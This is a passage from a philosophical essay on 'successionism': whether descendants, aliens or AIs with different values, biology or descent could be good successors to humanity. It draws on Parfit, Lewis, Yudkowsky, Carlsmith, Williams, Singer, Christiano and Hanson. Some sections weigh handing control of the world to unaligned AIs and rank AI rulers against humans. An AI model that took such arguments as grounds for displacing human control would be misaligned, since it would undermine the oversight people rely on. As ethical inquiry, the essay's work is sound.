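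The survivors' values also matter in a well-known case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Torres retells. Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the greatest difference between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thinks the difference between the two wars is far larger, because only total extinction rules out everything that later generations could have achieved. But suppose the surviving 1% and all their descendants were indifferent to art, science and justice. Someone who cares mainly about those achievements would then see little difference between the two wars. The usual reaction to Parfit's case assumes the survivors would want roughly what we want.

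### Lewis's conditioners

C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar and Christian writer, described how our descendants might lose their values without anybody dying. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943) he argues that what we call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, with nature as the instrument. A generation that learns to shape its descendants likewise gains power over them and leaves them with less power over themselves. Eventually one generation, using eugenics and scientific psychology, might be able to decide what everyone after it will be like. Lewis calls the few who would decide the Conditioners.

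Teachers in earlier ages had to obey the morality they passed on, but the Conditioners stand outside morality because they are choosing which conscience to produce in other people. They cannot appeal to a duty to posterity without assuming the answer, since a sense of duty is one of the things they have set out to design. Lewis thinks they can only follow whichever of their impulses is strongest at the time. He concludes that the Conditioners are no longer human in the sense that matters, and that the people they produce, though possibly happy, are artefacts.

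The Conditioners are a version of the indifferent survivors, and most readers will share Lewis's horror of them. Their subjects are harder to classify, because they have whatever values the Conditioners felt like giving them. A whim might give them exactly our values. Lewis would presumably still object, since they would love justice only because the Conditioners happened to feel like making them love it. So he objects partly to how people come by their values and partly to a few people holding so much power over the rest. A reader may hate the future he describes for either reason without having any view about alien values.

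The argument also has a gap, because people can question one of their values while relying on others, as judges do when they strike down a law by appeal to a constitution. A Conditioner who loves music could design people who love it too, and one who pities the sick could leave pity in. Conditioners would fall back on bare impulse only if they stopped believing in all their values at once, which the technology does not force them to do. Lewis thought that people who explain all morality away as instinct or custom were heading in that direction. He may have been right about some of them, but his claim is about a philosophical fashion, and better tools for shaping people are not evidence for it.

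### An offer to end pain

*Three Worlds Collide* (2009) is a story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI and a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A human starship meets two alien species. The Babyeaters eat most of their own conscious children and regard this as the essence of goodness. The Superhappies, who are much more powerful, have abolished pain among themselves. They are as appalled by human suffering as the humans are by the Babyeaters, and they propose a compromise that would alter all three species. Humans would lose pain and embarrassment, among other things, and the Superhappies would adopt some of the other species' values in return.

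Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, humanity undergoes the change. In the other, the crew blows up a star system with billions of people in it to cut the Superhappies off from the other human worlds. Readers who prefer the explosion accept an enormous number of deaths so that the remaining humans can go on feeling what humans feel. Loyalty to the species doesn't easily explain that preference, because the species would have survived in some form, and in comfort, under the Superhappies' plan.

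The preference also need not come from attachment to pain, since readers may object to the Superhappies imposing their plan by force. We could imagine a version in which clinics offer the same treatment, anyone may refuse it, and after two hundred years everybody has chosen to have it. A reader who objects only to the original story is objecting to the coercion, while one who objects to both versions thinks human life would lose something without pain and embarrassment, even if nobody were left to miss them.

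The humans in the story also have values that most readers will find repellent. Their society has legalised non-consensual sex, and the younger characters cannot see why their ancestors objected so strongly to it. It is still natural to side with them against the Superhappies. Readers who do so are accepting some alien values in their descendants, perhaps because the humans still joke, grieve and argue about right and wrong in ways we recognise.

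### Are other people as dangerous as an AI?

Yudkowsky believes that a future not shaped by human values would contain almost nothing of worth. In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether the reasoning behind this belief applies only to AIs.

1. If something very powerful shapes the future to fit values slightly different from mine, the result will be almost worthless by my values.
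2. Once advanced AI arrives, some very powerful agent probably will shape the future in this way.
3. Other people's values differ at least slightly from mine, and may still differ after we have all reflected on them.
4. So if the powerful agent were another human, the result would probably be almost worthless by my values too.

Yudkowsky supports the opening premise with examples. If the agent did not mind repetition, it might replay one perfect experience for ever. If it did not care about contact with reality, it might put everyone into machines that simulate a good life. Carlsmith traces the general idea to extremal Goodhart, in which two standards can agree about every familiar option and still disagree completely about the best option in an enormous range. He borrows Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco area that share a track through the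 city and then end in towns far apart. Utilitarians and religious believers both approve of giving to charity, but Alexander suggests that, taken to the limit, utilitarianism would lead to a universe filled with drugged rats, and religion would lead to us singing hymns for ever inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

Carlsmith uses his friends as examples of how people's values differ. Some of them would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or with simulated lives, so by Yudkowsky's standards they would ruin the future. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, often think alike and read the same blogs. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their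 families, and those wishes conflict even if everyone has the same idea of a good life.

Yudkowsky argues that AIs will not reach our values by reflecting, because the world corrects false beliefs but does not correct values in the same way. Carlsmith sees no obvious reason why humans should be different, and he calls the hope that reflection would make people's values converge a convenient and undefended empirical hypothesis. People share bodies, genes and ways of growing up, which may help, but nobody has shown that it helps enough.

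The same reasoning applies to my own future self. A book, a love affair or a bout of indigestion might change my values a little, and my future self would then be a danger to what I care about now. I could trust nobody with the future except myself at this moment. This refusal to put faith in any mind but one's own is the deeper atheism of the title. Carlsmith does not hold this view or attribute it to Yudkowsky, but he thinks that several of Yudkowsky's assumptions push toward it, and that anyone who wants to stop short of it has to give up or qualify one of them.

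If the argument works, humans with alien values are not unusual, and some may live among us today. The fact that our successors were human would then be no special reason to trust them.

The premise about slight differences is the most doubtful one. Suppose Carol and Dave each score every possible future, and the correlation between their scores is 0.9, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. If the scores follow the usual bell-curve model, a future 5 standard deviations above Carol's average will be, on average, 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 standard deviations above Dave's. However far Carol searches, Dave gets nine tenths of the benefit by this measure. The argument therefore works only if their agreement disappears at the extremes, so that Carol's perfect future is worth no more to Dave than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith himself notes that the argument needs a much fuller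 account of when and why this happens. He also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who says human faces are "fragile" in the same sense, because a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet programs that learn to draw faces from examples almost never leave out the nose.

Other critics reply that human concerns overlap in practice. Hardly anyone wants to remove the oxygen from the air, and most people care to some extent about what others want. Even selfish people can often agree on a plan. If each person wanted food only for himself, they could all support a machine that fed everyone. One critic adds that if new people with different values always made us worse off, ordinary population growth would be a disaster for each of us. But a world of 8 billion people probably offers each person better medicine and more inventions than a world of 800 million.

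These are good descriptions of life among people who trade and can resist coercion. They don't show what would happen if one person controlled everything, as in Carlsmith's scenario. Alexander's trains also run together for much of the way. Concern for other people's wishes is the best candidate for an exception. If a mother wants her son to have whatever he wants, giving her more power will get him more of it, even if their tastes have nothing in common. But some people with great power might stop caring what anyone else wants.

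Carlsmith hesitates for a similar reason. He thinks a great many humans would make a far better future than paperclips, but he is wary of judging anyone, human or AI, by what they would do as dictator of the universe. People have never shared a single set of values. They live together partly because of shared norms, but also because checks and balances keep any of them from gaining unlimited power. On this view, much of the problem is the concentration of power, and an AI is frightening partly because it might end the balance that protects us from each other. Carlsmith adds that a balance of power is not enough, since a world divided between AIs that want staples and AIs that want thumbtacks would be balanced but still bad for anyone who wants neither.

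The cases about human survivors usually leave out whether the survivors make room for people with other values. If the smell composers control the whole Earth and tolerate nothing else, little that we value will remain. If they leave a valley to people who prefer friendship and chess, most readers will think much better of the composers.

### What our ancestors would think of us

We are ourselves descended from people who would have found our values alien. A monk in Paris in 1200 would have believed that the point of human life was the salvation of souls. If he could see the city today, he would find tourists in the cathedral, banks lending at interest and unbelievers going unpunished. He might well think that later generations had lost the one thing that mattered. Yet few of us think it would have been better if humanity had ended with his generation.

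One explanation is that the monk would not conclude this either. Suppose he had to rank three futures, in which his descendants keep the faith, turn out like us, or never exist. He would rank the faithful descendants first, but he might prefer us to nobody, especially once he noticed that we still sing to our babies and bury our dead with ceremony. If so, the example suggests that descendants with alien values can be better than none, though not that they are as good as descendants who share one's values.

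Our approval of past changes in human values is not evidence that biology matters, because humans were present before and after those changes. Nor should it reassure us much about the future. We judge the past by our current values, so we naturally approve of the changes that led to them. A cruel society in the year 3000 could likewise be glad that its ancestors' aversion to cruelty had died out. If we approve of past changes only because they led to our own values, we have no reason to expect that we will approve of the next ones.

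Perhaps we approve because of how the changes happened. People gave up slavery partly because they listened to arguments and to the testimony of former slaves. If historians discovered that opposition to slavery spread in the nineteenth century because a foreign power had put a drug in the water, we would be disturbed, but hardly anyone would want slavery back. So the result matters to us whatever produced it. If people in the year 3000 decided, after centuries of free and well-informed discussion, that it is wrong to grieve for the dead, some of us would be sure they had made a mistake. Others would wonder whether they had understood something we have missed, and anyone who wonders this also gives weight to how the change happened.

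The people of the year 3000 may not have alien values. Value continuity includes what humans would come to care about after reflection, and if the discussion went well, these people have found out what that is. We can't fully judge the survivors from a thought experiment that describes their beliefs but not how they came to hold them.

The philosopher Handfield argues in *A good exit* that the most important reasons to prolong our species are partial ones, which will arise from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. If he is right, the smell composers have strong reasons to continue, because they love their children and have symphonies of smell to finish. Our low opinion of their lives does not weaken those reasons. It matters to what we should do now to influence their values, but much less to whether they should carry on once they exist.

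### Cultural drift

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks we should expect large changes in values. Writers who fear AI often say its values will be too different from ours for us to trust it with the future. Hanson replies, in Carlsmith's summary, that the same is true of future humans if nothing unusual happens. Anyone who rejects every future with unfamiliar values must therefore reject nearly every long future, with or without AI.

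Hanson thinks change can be harmful even when it is normal. In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024) he argues that many cultures once competed, and that famine, war and disease eliminated those whose customs served them badly. Today there are far fewer separate cultures, these pressures are weaker, and customs change faster. Cultures can therefore drift into habits that undermine them. His main example is the worldwide fall in birth rates. He expects that small, inward-looking groups with many children, such as the Amish, may eventually replace the present mainstream.

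His standard is whether a culture lasts, which is different from whether its values are good. A cruel society with large families would meet it. But his forecast gives us a more realistic case than the smell composers. Suppose that in 2400 nearly everyone lives much as the Amish do now. These people love their families, work hard and help their neighbours, so hardly any reader would say that humanity had ended. A reader who cares most about science and opera might still count it as a great loss, and ordinary human history could bring it about without AI.

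Some people are calm about human values drifting but horrified by AIs whose values differ from ours by the same amount. They could be giving weight to biology, but they could also expect the AIs to change things in ten years instead of a thousand, or believe that human nature limits how far human values can drift. People in every known culture get hungry, fall in love and worry about their children, and an AI may do none of these things. A better test would stipulate that the AIs arrive gradually, over a thousand years, and hold exactly the values that humans would have drifted to by the year 3000. Then neither pace nor human nature could explain a preference for the humans. If the preference remained, it might come from biology, or from the thought that those humans, unlike the AIs, would be our descendants.

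## What do cases about aliens show?

Intelligent aliens would not be human or descend from us, and an author can give them any values. At the end of *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams imagines benevolent, fair-minded and farsighted alien visitors who study our history and decide that our prejudices are beyond reform, so this part of the universe will never improve until we are removed. If they are right about the facts, Williams thinks the only question left to ask is "Which side are you on?"

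### Mattering to us

Williams first rejects the idea that the universe has a scale of importance on which humans could rank high or low. Renaissance admirers of humanity put us near the top of such a scale. Luther thought we had fallen terribly, but also that our fall was a central concern of God's. Bertrand Russell, dwelling on the vastness of space, seemed to put us near the bottom. In Williams's view, people who find human life absurd because the universe is so large think we have failed a test of importance, when no such test exists.

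Humans can still be important to humans, and Williams thinks our special concern for them need not express more than that. Critics such as the philosopher Peter Singer call this concern speciesism and think we should consider instead whether a creature is self-aware, rational or able to suffer. Williams asks why those properties should count if being human does not. If they count because we value them, then being human can count too, since we also value human beings. If they count because a world that contains them is better no matter who is judging, then the critics are still assuming a cosmic scale of value.

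Utilitarians often try to correct for bias by imagining an ideal observer who feels everyone's suffering equally. Williams replies that even a few seconds of this would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who acted on it would annihilate the planet. Singer and Julian Savulescu object that the observer would feel the world's happiness as well. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams by doubting that any amount of pleasure would console a sane mind that felt all the world's pain. Grau may be right about what a mind can bear, but that doesn't show that the world's suffering outweighs its happiness. Similarly, a surgeon who felt every patient's pain could not operate, but this doesn't show that operations do more harm than good.

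Williams then describes several kinds of aliens. Some are kind but unforgettably disgusting, with faces that seem to seethe with worms, and they want to live very close to us. Others are good-looking and reasonable, and have long run peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence causes trouble, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some other peculiarities. The last group wants to remove us altogether.

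Humans would divide into resisters and collaborators. The resisters would appeal to loyalty to their species. Williams thinks we already have this ethical concept and rely on it whenever we rush to a burning building merely because there are human beings inside. He thinks we never need to spell it out because no other creature we know of can appeal to its own species in reply. The principled collaborators would appeal to moral principles they share with the aliens. If those principles favoured removing humanity, some collaborators might hesitate, but Williams does not see how they could be sure their hesitation was not another self-serving prejudice. He therefore argues that people who want to justify everything from an impartial standpoint must either accept human extinction if wise judges favour it or admit that loyalty to humanity is a reason in its own right.

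The versions test different attachments. The reforming aliens kill nobody and leave the species intact, so a person who resists them is defending human customs, or the freedom to keep them, rather than human biology. A person who resists the aliens who want us gone may just object to being killed, since Williams doesn't say how the aliens would remove us. But they might only ask us to stop having children. Someone who would refuse even that request, while granting that the aliens were right about everything else, comes much closer to showing loyalty to the species.

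Even then, the loyalty is a reason to favor one's own group, so a successionist could agree with everything Williams says about it and still think the aliens' future is better.

### Loyalty and racism

Singer answers Williams's question by saying that he would be on the side that does what is right, and would distrust any instinct to back his own tribe or species. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair-minded and well-informed judge would ever find it necessary to remove us, but he would accept the verdict if it really were necessary. Savulescu thinks self-interest could justify a person in resisting, but as Grau points out, this leaves open whether morality would permit it. Savulescu also allows that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line, a conclusion close to Shiller's. So Williams and his critics largely agree about where impartial principles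 could lead, but disagree about whether that discredits the principles.

They also disagree about whether loyalty to humanity is any better than racism. Williams sees a difference in how people have defended the two attitudes. When racists had to justify themselves, they made false claims about the intelligence or character of their victims. People who favour humans usually just say "it's a human being" and see no need for a further reason. Savulescu replies that this difference is an accident of history, because a racist could also just say "he's white". Grau answers that Williams was describing how people have actually behaved, and never claimed that the difference proved favouring humans to be acceptable. This clears Williams of a mistake but doesn't show that loyalty to humanity is better than racism, since people can be racist without trying to justify it.

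Williams has another reply, which works better for other animals than for aliens. Other animals can't ask us to justify ourselves, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. A white man who thinks this is the only question about black people is already prejudiced. But aliens who can cross space and discuss principles could demand a justification, and Williams says that anyone who thought the only question was how we should treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem. The same would be true of AIs that could argue their own case, and these are the beings most likely to succeed us, so his reply doesn't work for them.

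The comparison with racism is unfair if it implies that people who value humanity feel contempt for aliens, because few of them do. *Slandering Speciesism* observes that people have generally thought that being human is enough to give someone our moral status, but not that it is required. Audiences of *Star Wars*, for example, readily accept the aliens in the cantina as their equals.

### Which humanity?

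Savulescu also argues that species membership is arbitrary. He says being human is a matter of chromosomes or the ability to interbreed, and neither has moral significance in itself. He asks us to imagine discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon instead of carbon. We probably would not care much, so he concludes that species can't be what matters to us.

The case of the silicon people is a better test of whether biology matters than Williams's aliens, because so much else stays the same. The silicon people already have jobs, friends and everyday opinions, and neither group is trying to remove the other. But we would have lived beside them for years before discovering what they were made of, and affection for particular neighbours may explain why we would not turn against them. We can remove this confound by imagining that the silicon people all live in a distant country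 that we have never visited. Most of us would still think of them as people with an unusual chemistry.

Grau accepts the verdict but not the conclusion. He thinks Williams was appealing to the everyday idea of a human being, which is much older than genetics, and that the silicon people would fall under it. The philosopher Sophie-Grace Chappell, discussing a similar case, would say instead that we had accepted a second species as moral persons. Grau doubts that much depends on which description we choose. Like Grau, Patrone's *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (2013) defends the moral relevance of being human against Savulescu's attack.

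The choice between Grau's and Chappell's descriptions matters a good deal for succession. If Grau is right, people can be loyal to humanity without caring about biological continuity, because a world of silicon people would count as human. Their loyalty might then extend to some AIs, depending on how closely an AI has to resemble us to count as human in the everyday sense. On Chappell's description, the silicon people are our equals but not our kind, and someone could still regret a future in which only they remained. Williams's defenders have protected his view from the charge of arbitrariness by moving it away from the claim that biology is what counts.

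Savulescu also argues that we really value personhood, meaning capacities such as self-awareness and reason. He points out that doctors disconnect the feeding tubes of patients who will never regain consciousness. Grau replies with an example from the philosopher Cora Diamond, which is that we do not eat our dead, even though a corpse has no self-awareness. This shows that our practices give weight to being human as well as to being a person, but not that they should. McMahan judges each being by its own characteristics and is willing to let his theory challenge the custom. He argues in *Our Fellow Creatures* (2005) that neither belonging to the human species nor taking part in a human form of life is enough to give a being a higher moral status than any animal. He adds in *The ethics of killing* that favouring our species may dull our concern for other creatures, as nationalism can dull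 concern for foreigners.

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, imagine a burning building with a benevolent extraterrestrial in one room and a human in another. If the human is permanently unconscious, they think we must save the extraterrestrial. If the human is an ordinary person, they think we may plausibly choose the human. They trace this permission to the history, which humans share only with one another, of developing the capacities that make us persons.

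They regard the resulting reason as very weak, perhaps no more than a tie-breaker. One can test how weak it is by putting two extraterrestrials in the first room, then five, then a hundred. Many people would save a brother instead of two strangers, and if they would also save an unknown human instead of two extraterrestrials, their loyalty to humanity is more than a tie-breaker. If they would save the two extraterrestrials instead, that loyalty could not justify giving up much for a human future. However, the rescue cases concern people who already exist, and a reason to save a human from a fire may not be a reason to prefer that humans are born.

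### An alien fleet

Scott Alexander, in *Should The Future Be Human?*, uses aliens to explain why he would resist even AI successors with admirable qualities. He imagines that scientists detect a massive fleet heading for Earth, translate some of its messages, and learn that the aliens plan to kill everyone and take the planet's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably have hopes and dreams like ours, but we could still defeat them with a science-fiction trick such as a microbe or a computer virus. Alexander thinks we should do so, and bets that even Larry Page would agree.

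Alexander doubts that this is speciesism. A Native American who did not want English colonists to wipe out his people was not a racist, and Alexander thinks the rights to life, liberty and property explain both cases. He adds that aliens who want to kill us are not as superior as they think.

The Native American comparison is the best evidence that biology has little to do with the verdict. Colonists and natives belonged to the same species, and the natives still had good reason to resist. We would also fight the fleet just as hard if its crew had the same plan but were humans, descended from people whom an earlier visitor took from Earth 50,000 years ago. The verdict therefore shows that we object to massacre and conquest, as nearly every successionist does, and gives no evidence that we value our biology.

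In a fairer test, the aliens would arrive too late to harm anybody. Suppose people freely choose to have fewer and fewer children, and the last human dies, old and contented, in 2600. The aliens land a century later. They are conscious, live as distinct individuals and care about what we cared about. They would never have taken an inhabited planet, and they settle this one because it is empty.

Nobody's rights to life, liberty or property are at stake any longer, so if rights were the whole explanation, the objection to the aliens should disappear. For most readers it probably would. Few would prefer an empty Earth to one with a civilisation that loves music and argues about justice. Someone who did would be treating the presence of non-humans as bad in itself, which is a much stronger attitude than loyalty to humans.

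Many of the same readers would still think it better if humanity had lived on. That regret would be just as fitting if no aliens ever came. It could be about the loss of our biological species, the end of a particular thing with a long history, as in Cohen's conservatism, or the broken line of descent. Another case separates biology from the other two. On a distant planet, no intelligent life has yet appeared. In one future, evolution there happens to produce creatures with exactly our anatomy and genes. In the other, it produces creatures with eight limbs and no bones. Both species would have the same values and equally good lives, and neither would be related to us or replace anyone. A reader who doesn't mind which of them evolves attaches no value to human biology as such, though they may still regret the end of the human line on Earth.

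In the peaceful arrival case, the future will seem much better to many people if the aliens dig up our libraries, learn our languages and perform our operas. This detail can mislead, because those aliens have learned from us, and descent includes teaching as well as birth. To keep descent out of the case, the author has to specify that every book has decayed before the aliens land.

### Handing over the keys

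In these stories the aliens come to us, but in 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked whether we should ever create aliens and put them in charge. He calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operators want, and he thinks that at least some unaligned AIs would be good successors. People often picture an unaligned AI as a machine for making paperclips. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, which quotes Christiano, suggests that this stereotype explains much of their pessimism about such AIs.

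He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of building an aligned AI. He mainly considers what the AI would do with the other stars and galaxies and leaves aside what would happen to people on Earth, so killing hardly affects the comparison. If extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 90% as much as a future with aligned AI, and a future with a good successor must be worth more than that.

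The invented respondents from earlier sections can apply the same test. Anna gives 90 points to humans with our values, 60 to AIs with our values and 0 to an empty planet. If aligned AI would lead to the future she scores at 90, Christiano's gamble is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81 points to her, so she would refuse to hand over control even to AIs that share our values. She would change her mind only if the risk of extinction rose above one third, because (1 − 1/3) × 90 = 60. Ben, who gives the same AIs 20 points, would refuse until the risk passed seven ninths, or about 78%. The highest risk that people would accept to avoid a handover thus measures how much they think they would lose by it.

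Christiano's example of a good successor is a civilisation inside a computer. Engineers simulate the Earth, restarting as often as necessary, until evolution produces intelligent creatures with a civilisation slightly less mature than ours. They then show the creatures the real world and give them control of it. The creatures might think a thousand times faster than we do, so they would soon overtake us. They are artificial, but nobody designed their values, and in that respect they are more like aliens than the AIs that companies build now.

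One argument for trusting them is the golden rule. Christiano would hesitate to harm the people of Alpha Centauri for our benefit, for the same reasons he would hesitate to let one country harm another. If the simulated creatures came from exactly the same range of possible civilisations as we did, he would find it very compelling that we should treat them as we would want them to treat us.

He adds an argument that he calls completely insane. Suppose every civilisation in the universe adopted the plan. Each would give up its own world and receive another from whoever had simulated it, and all would avoid the 10% risk. Selfish civilisations could cheat by accepting a new world and keeping the old one. The simulators would therefore first test the civilisations they simulated, and release only those that would have made the same offer to others. If one civilisation in ten would do so, finding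 a suitable one would take about ten attempts. We can't rule out that we are in such a test, which gives even a selfish person some reason to be generous.

Neither argument relies on biology, and descent hardly matters to either. Values do matter, but the simulators look for only one, a willingness to deal fairly with strangers. The creatures may hate our music and find our families strange. Christiano has a weak intuition that such details matter no more to a civilisation's worth than whether its planet is 10% smaller than ours.

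Still, he would much prefer to build an aligned AI, which would let people keep thinking about what they want before they do anything irreversible. They could still choose the simulated creatures later. He also fears that companies could build AIs that are very good at seeming human, and that misplaced sympathy might lead people to hand the universe to something with the aims of an automated PepsiCo. He distinguishes an AI that can suffer, and so deserves kindness, from an AI whose goals we should be glad to see fulfilled. We might owe a great deal to the first kind without being obliged to give it control of the universe. He guessed that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms might recover a quarter of the value we would lose by failing at alignment, but he thought more reflection could move the figure to zero or to over 90%.

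Some readers objected that Christiano's simulated creatures were not an example of an unaligned successor. They argued that if we would gladly hand our world to these creatures, we must expect them to share our values at some level, which makes them aligned in every way that matters. Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. Under Christiano's definition, creatures that never try to do what we want are unaligned, even if they value everything we value.

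The rest of the objection fails because approving of someone's values doesn't require sharing them. A mother who hates chess can be delighted that her son loves it, because she values his having something to love, and he need not share that value. We could likewise welcome creatures that enjoy things we can't. The objectors are right that approval has to start from some value of ours, and that few people would approve of creatures that cared only about causing pain. But the overlap between the creatures' values and ours could be small, and the case doesn't show how small.

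### Humans or aliens in charge?

In 2022 a transhumanist who works on AI safety ranked four possible rulers of the part of the universe we could reach by how well they would use it. From best to worst, they were humans with the help of a friendly superintelligence, humans without one, a randomly chosen alien species, and a misaligned AI. The writer guessed that the value of the future falls by a large factor at each step.

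The writer ranks aliens below unaided humans because what we care about is complicated, and another species would be unlikely to arrive at the same combination. The ranking does not come from loyalty to the species, since the writer sees nothing inherently worse about silicon minds than biological ones, and would like us eventually to improve our brains dramatically or even replace ourselves with a new sort of mind. Misaligned AIs rank lower still because evolution did not shape them. Aliens that evolved among rivals, partners and offspring might have some concerns that we would recognise, whereas an AI trained to be clever as quickly as possible might have none.

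Consciousness affects the ranking too. The writer gave odds of 1 to 2 or 1 to 3 that many advanced alien species are conscious, and thought misaligned AIs were even less likely to be conscious. A reader who imagines every alien as conscious is therefore judging a better future than the one the writer ranked third.

The writer also thinks it would be good to meet aliens, even though we would then control less of the universe. One example is a race of ant-people who would happily kill us and lay eggs in our bodies if a treaty backed by force did not stop them. We could trade with them, be charmed by them and wish them well, even if they showed us no kindness in return. Wishing others well is a human value that the ant-people lack, so the writer would not give them some of our stars just to make the shares equal, although fairness would count for something.

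This ranking is partly a prediction about what a typical alien species would want, and no alien species has been observed. It also assumes that humans agree with one another much more than they would agree with aliens, which Carlsmith's argument about powerful people gives reason to doubt. If an author stipulates that the aliens are conscious and care about exactly what we care about, almost all the reasons for ranking them below humans disappear.

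Neither side has to take everything. Williams mentions that humans and aliens who were too different to live together could agree not to attack each other and live far apart. An essay in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, proposes a similar bargain with AIs, in which present human values would govern the space around us and distant regions would go to whatever is objectively most valuable. Someone who would accept this bargain wants humans to have a secure place in the future but does not need them to have all of it. Someone who would accept it with AIs that people had built, but not with equally wise and kind aliens, must care about the origin of those who share the future with us.

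## Does it matter whether our successors descend from us?

Successors descend from us if they come from us through birth, design or teaching, whatever they are made of and whatever they value. Human children normally share our biology and values as well as descending from us. An AI that we built would descend from us without being human. An alien who happened to agree with us would share only our values.

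| Successor | Human biology | Our values | Descent from us |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children who care about what we care about | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Children who reject all of it | Yes | No | Yes |
| AIs that we build, with our values | No | Yes | Yes |
| AIs that we build, with alien values | No | No | Yes |
| Aliens who happen to share our values | No | Yes | No |

Biological continuity always includes descent, so a comparison between humans and AIs can change both biology and descent. If a reader imagines AIs with no particular origin, any loss the reader feels may be partly about the lack of a link to us.

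### Mind children

Machines seen as our offspring are often called "mind children", after the roboticist Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988). Moravec compared the machines of his day to newborns that need constant care, and expected them to become as complex as we are within a century. People already store much of their culture outside their genes, in libraries and computers. Moravec argued that once machines can maintain, copy and improve themselves, they will pass culture from one generation of machines to the next without us, and our DNA will no longer be needed. He also regretted that ordinary reproduction saves so little of a person, since the genes usually survive in relatives but much of what the person learned is lost at death.

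The name "mind children" is still in use. In *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) reports that the host of a Silicon Valley dinner congratulated his guests on being the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, since they could upload their minds instead. But uploading is supposed to let an existing person survive rather than create a new person, as having a child does.

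In August 2023, the economist Robin Hanson turned the metaphor into an argument in his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*.

1. Your "genes" are whatever parts of you code for your behaviour and that of your descendants.
2. For at least the last ten thousand years, most human genes in this sense have been in culture and not in DNA.
3. We are giving AIs tendencies to value laughter, love, friendship, law and liberty, and AIs that build better AIs will tend to pass these on.
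4. So AIs will carry our genes and will literally be our descendants.
5. Natural selection favours creatures that favour their descendants, even very different ones, so to fight AIs because they are strange is "a huge evolutionary mistake".

Hanson compares AIs to people who might one day live in space. Someone could argue that nobody should leave Earth, because space is bigger and its inhabitants might eventually dominate or even kill those who stayed behind. Hanson thinks it might make sense to side with your own group once both groups exist. Before then, both are just possible descendants, and evolution gives us no general reason to be hostile to one kind.

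Even if all five steps are right, an evolutionary mistake need not be a mistake in any other sense. A man who raises one adopted daughter when he could have fathered hundreds of children through a sperm bank has done badly in evolutionary terms, but he has no reason to regret it. Hanson also gives the AIs many of our values in his third step. A reader who likes them may be responding to their love and laughter, and might like aliens with those traits just as much.

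### What counts as a descendant?

*Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) argues that Hanson's definition merges two kinds of inheritance: genetic, through DNA, and cultural, through memes such as habits, songs and beliefs. AIs would probably inherit our memes but not our DNA. On this view, people who protest against replacement are siding with one lineage against a competing one, which isn't an evolutionary mistake. Hanson's definition would also count the gut bacteria we excrete as our descendants.

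Within a family, genetic and cultural inheritance are hard to tell apart. In *Family History*, the philosopher David Velleman wonders whether his drive to succeed came from how his grandfather raised his mother and how she raised him, or from his great-grandparents' genes. Most people can leave such questions open because their parents gave them both their genes and their upbringing. With AIs we have to decide which kind of inheritance we care about, because an AI could acquire our ambition only through culture.

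Descent may also come in degrees. One writer with some sympathy for Hanson complains that Hanson and his opponents both talk as if AIs must be either wholly our descendants or not our descendants at all. This writer cares how much of their own inheritance, including culture, the successors embody. If AIs end up with whatever values are easiest to build in, the writer would not call them descendants. If AIs copy the culture of influential people, the writer would be partly glad that people who share something with the writer were reproducing, and partly worried that the AIs embodied too much of other people's values.

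Biological descent gets diluted too. A child inherits half of a parent's genes and a grandchild about a quarter. After ten generations the average share is (1/2)^10, or about 0.1%. Rulli (2014), in *Preferring a Genetically-Related Child*, concludes that having children is not a means to genetic immortality. Culture doesn't have to halve with each generation, since a woman's distant descendants can still speak her whole language. Someone who wants as much of themselves as possible to last might therefore do better with AIs than with great-great-grandchildren. But the dilution won't matter to a person who wants an unbroken chain of parents and children, because each parent and child in the chain are as closely related as the first pair.

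A further objection is that we make many things we would never treat as children. Hanson had already argued in 2012 that it matters little whether our powerful descendants are machine or meat. Rob Bensinger, who reposted the argument in *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, replies that we could call the design of a nuclear weapon or a computer virus our child, but we would not adopt the same policies for it as for our actual descendants. Anyone who treats AIs as descendants has to show that they resemble descendants in the ways that matter. Bensinger also rejects the comparison between choosing an AI's values and brainwashing a child. Developers who can build either a friendly or an unfriendly AI have to choose one, and neither choice overrides the wishes of an existing AI.

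Hanson accepts such examples. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he says he means "descendant" literally, as a term from the general theory of Darwinian selection. If you kick some pebbles and they knock other pebbles along, those are technically your descendants, though poor ones, because they share few of your features and soon stop. A computer virus that can alter its own copies is a better descendant, and so is a novel that leads other authors to write similar novels. He thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those that inherit more of our features, need our support most, do least harm to our other descendants and are likely to spread widely.

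But these four qualities are about how much the successors resemble us, what they need, how they behave and how well they will do, not whether they descend from us. Once pebbles count as descendants, being a descendant is no longer much of a reason for anything, so the reasons have to come from these other qualities. The list doesn't clearly support replacement either, because AIs that crowded out our human descendants would be harming some of our other descendants.

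In another essay, *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, Hanson asks readers which of the causes that shaped them they embrace, and which they reject as errors. At one extreme, a person identifies only with winning at natural selection, and rejects any trait that won't help their descendants win. That person could welcome whichever successors spread furthest. Someone who also embraces a few accidental traits, such as a love of singing, will want successors that sing, and may prefer an unrelated successor that sings to a descendant that doesn't.

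### Hostile children and like-minded strangers

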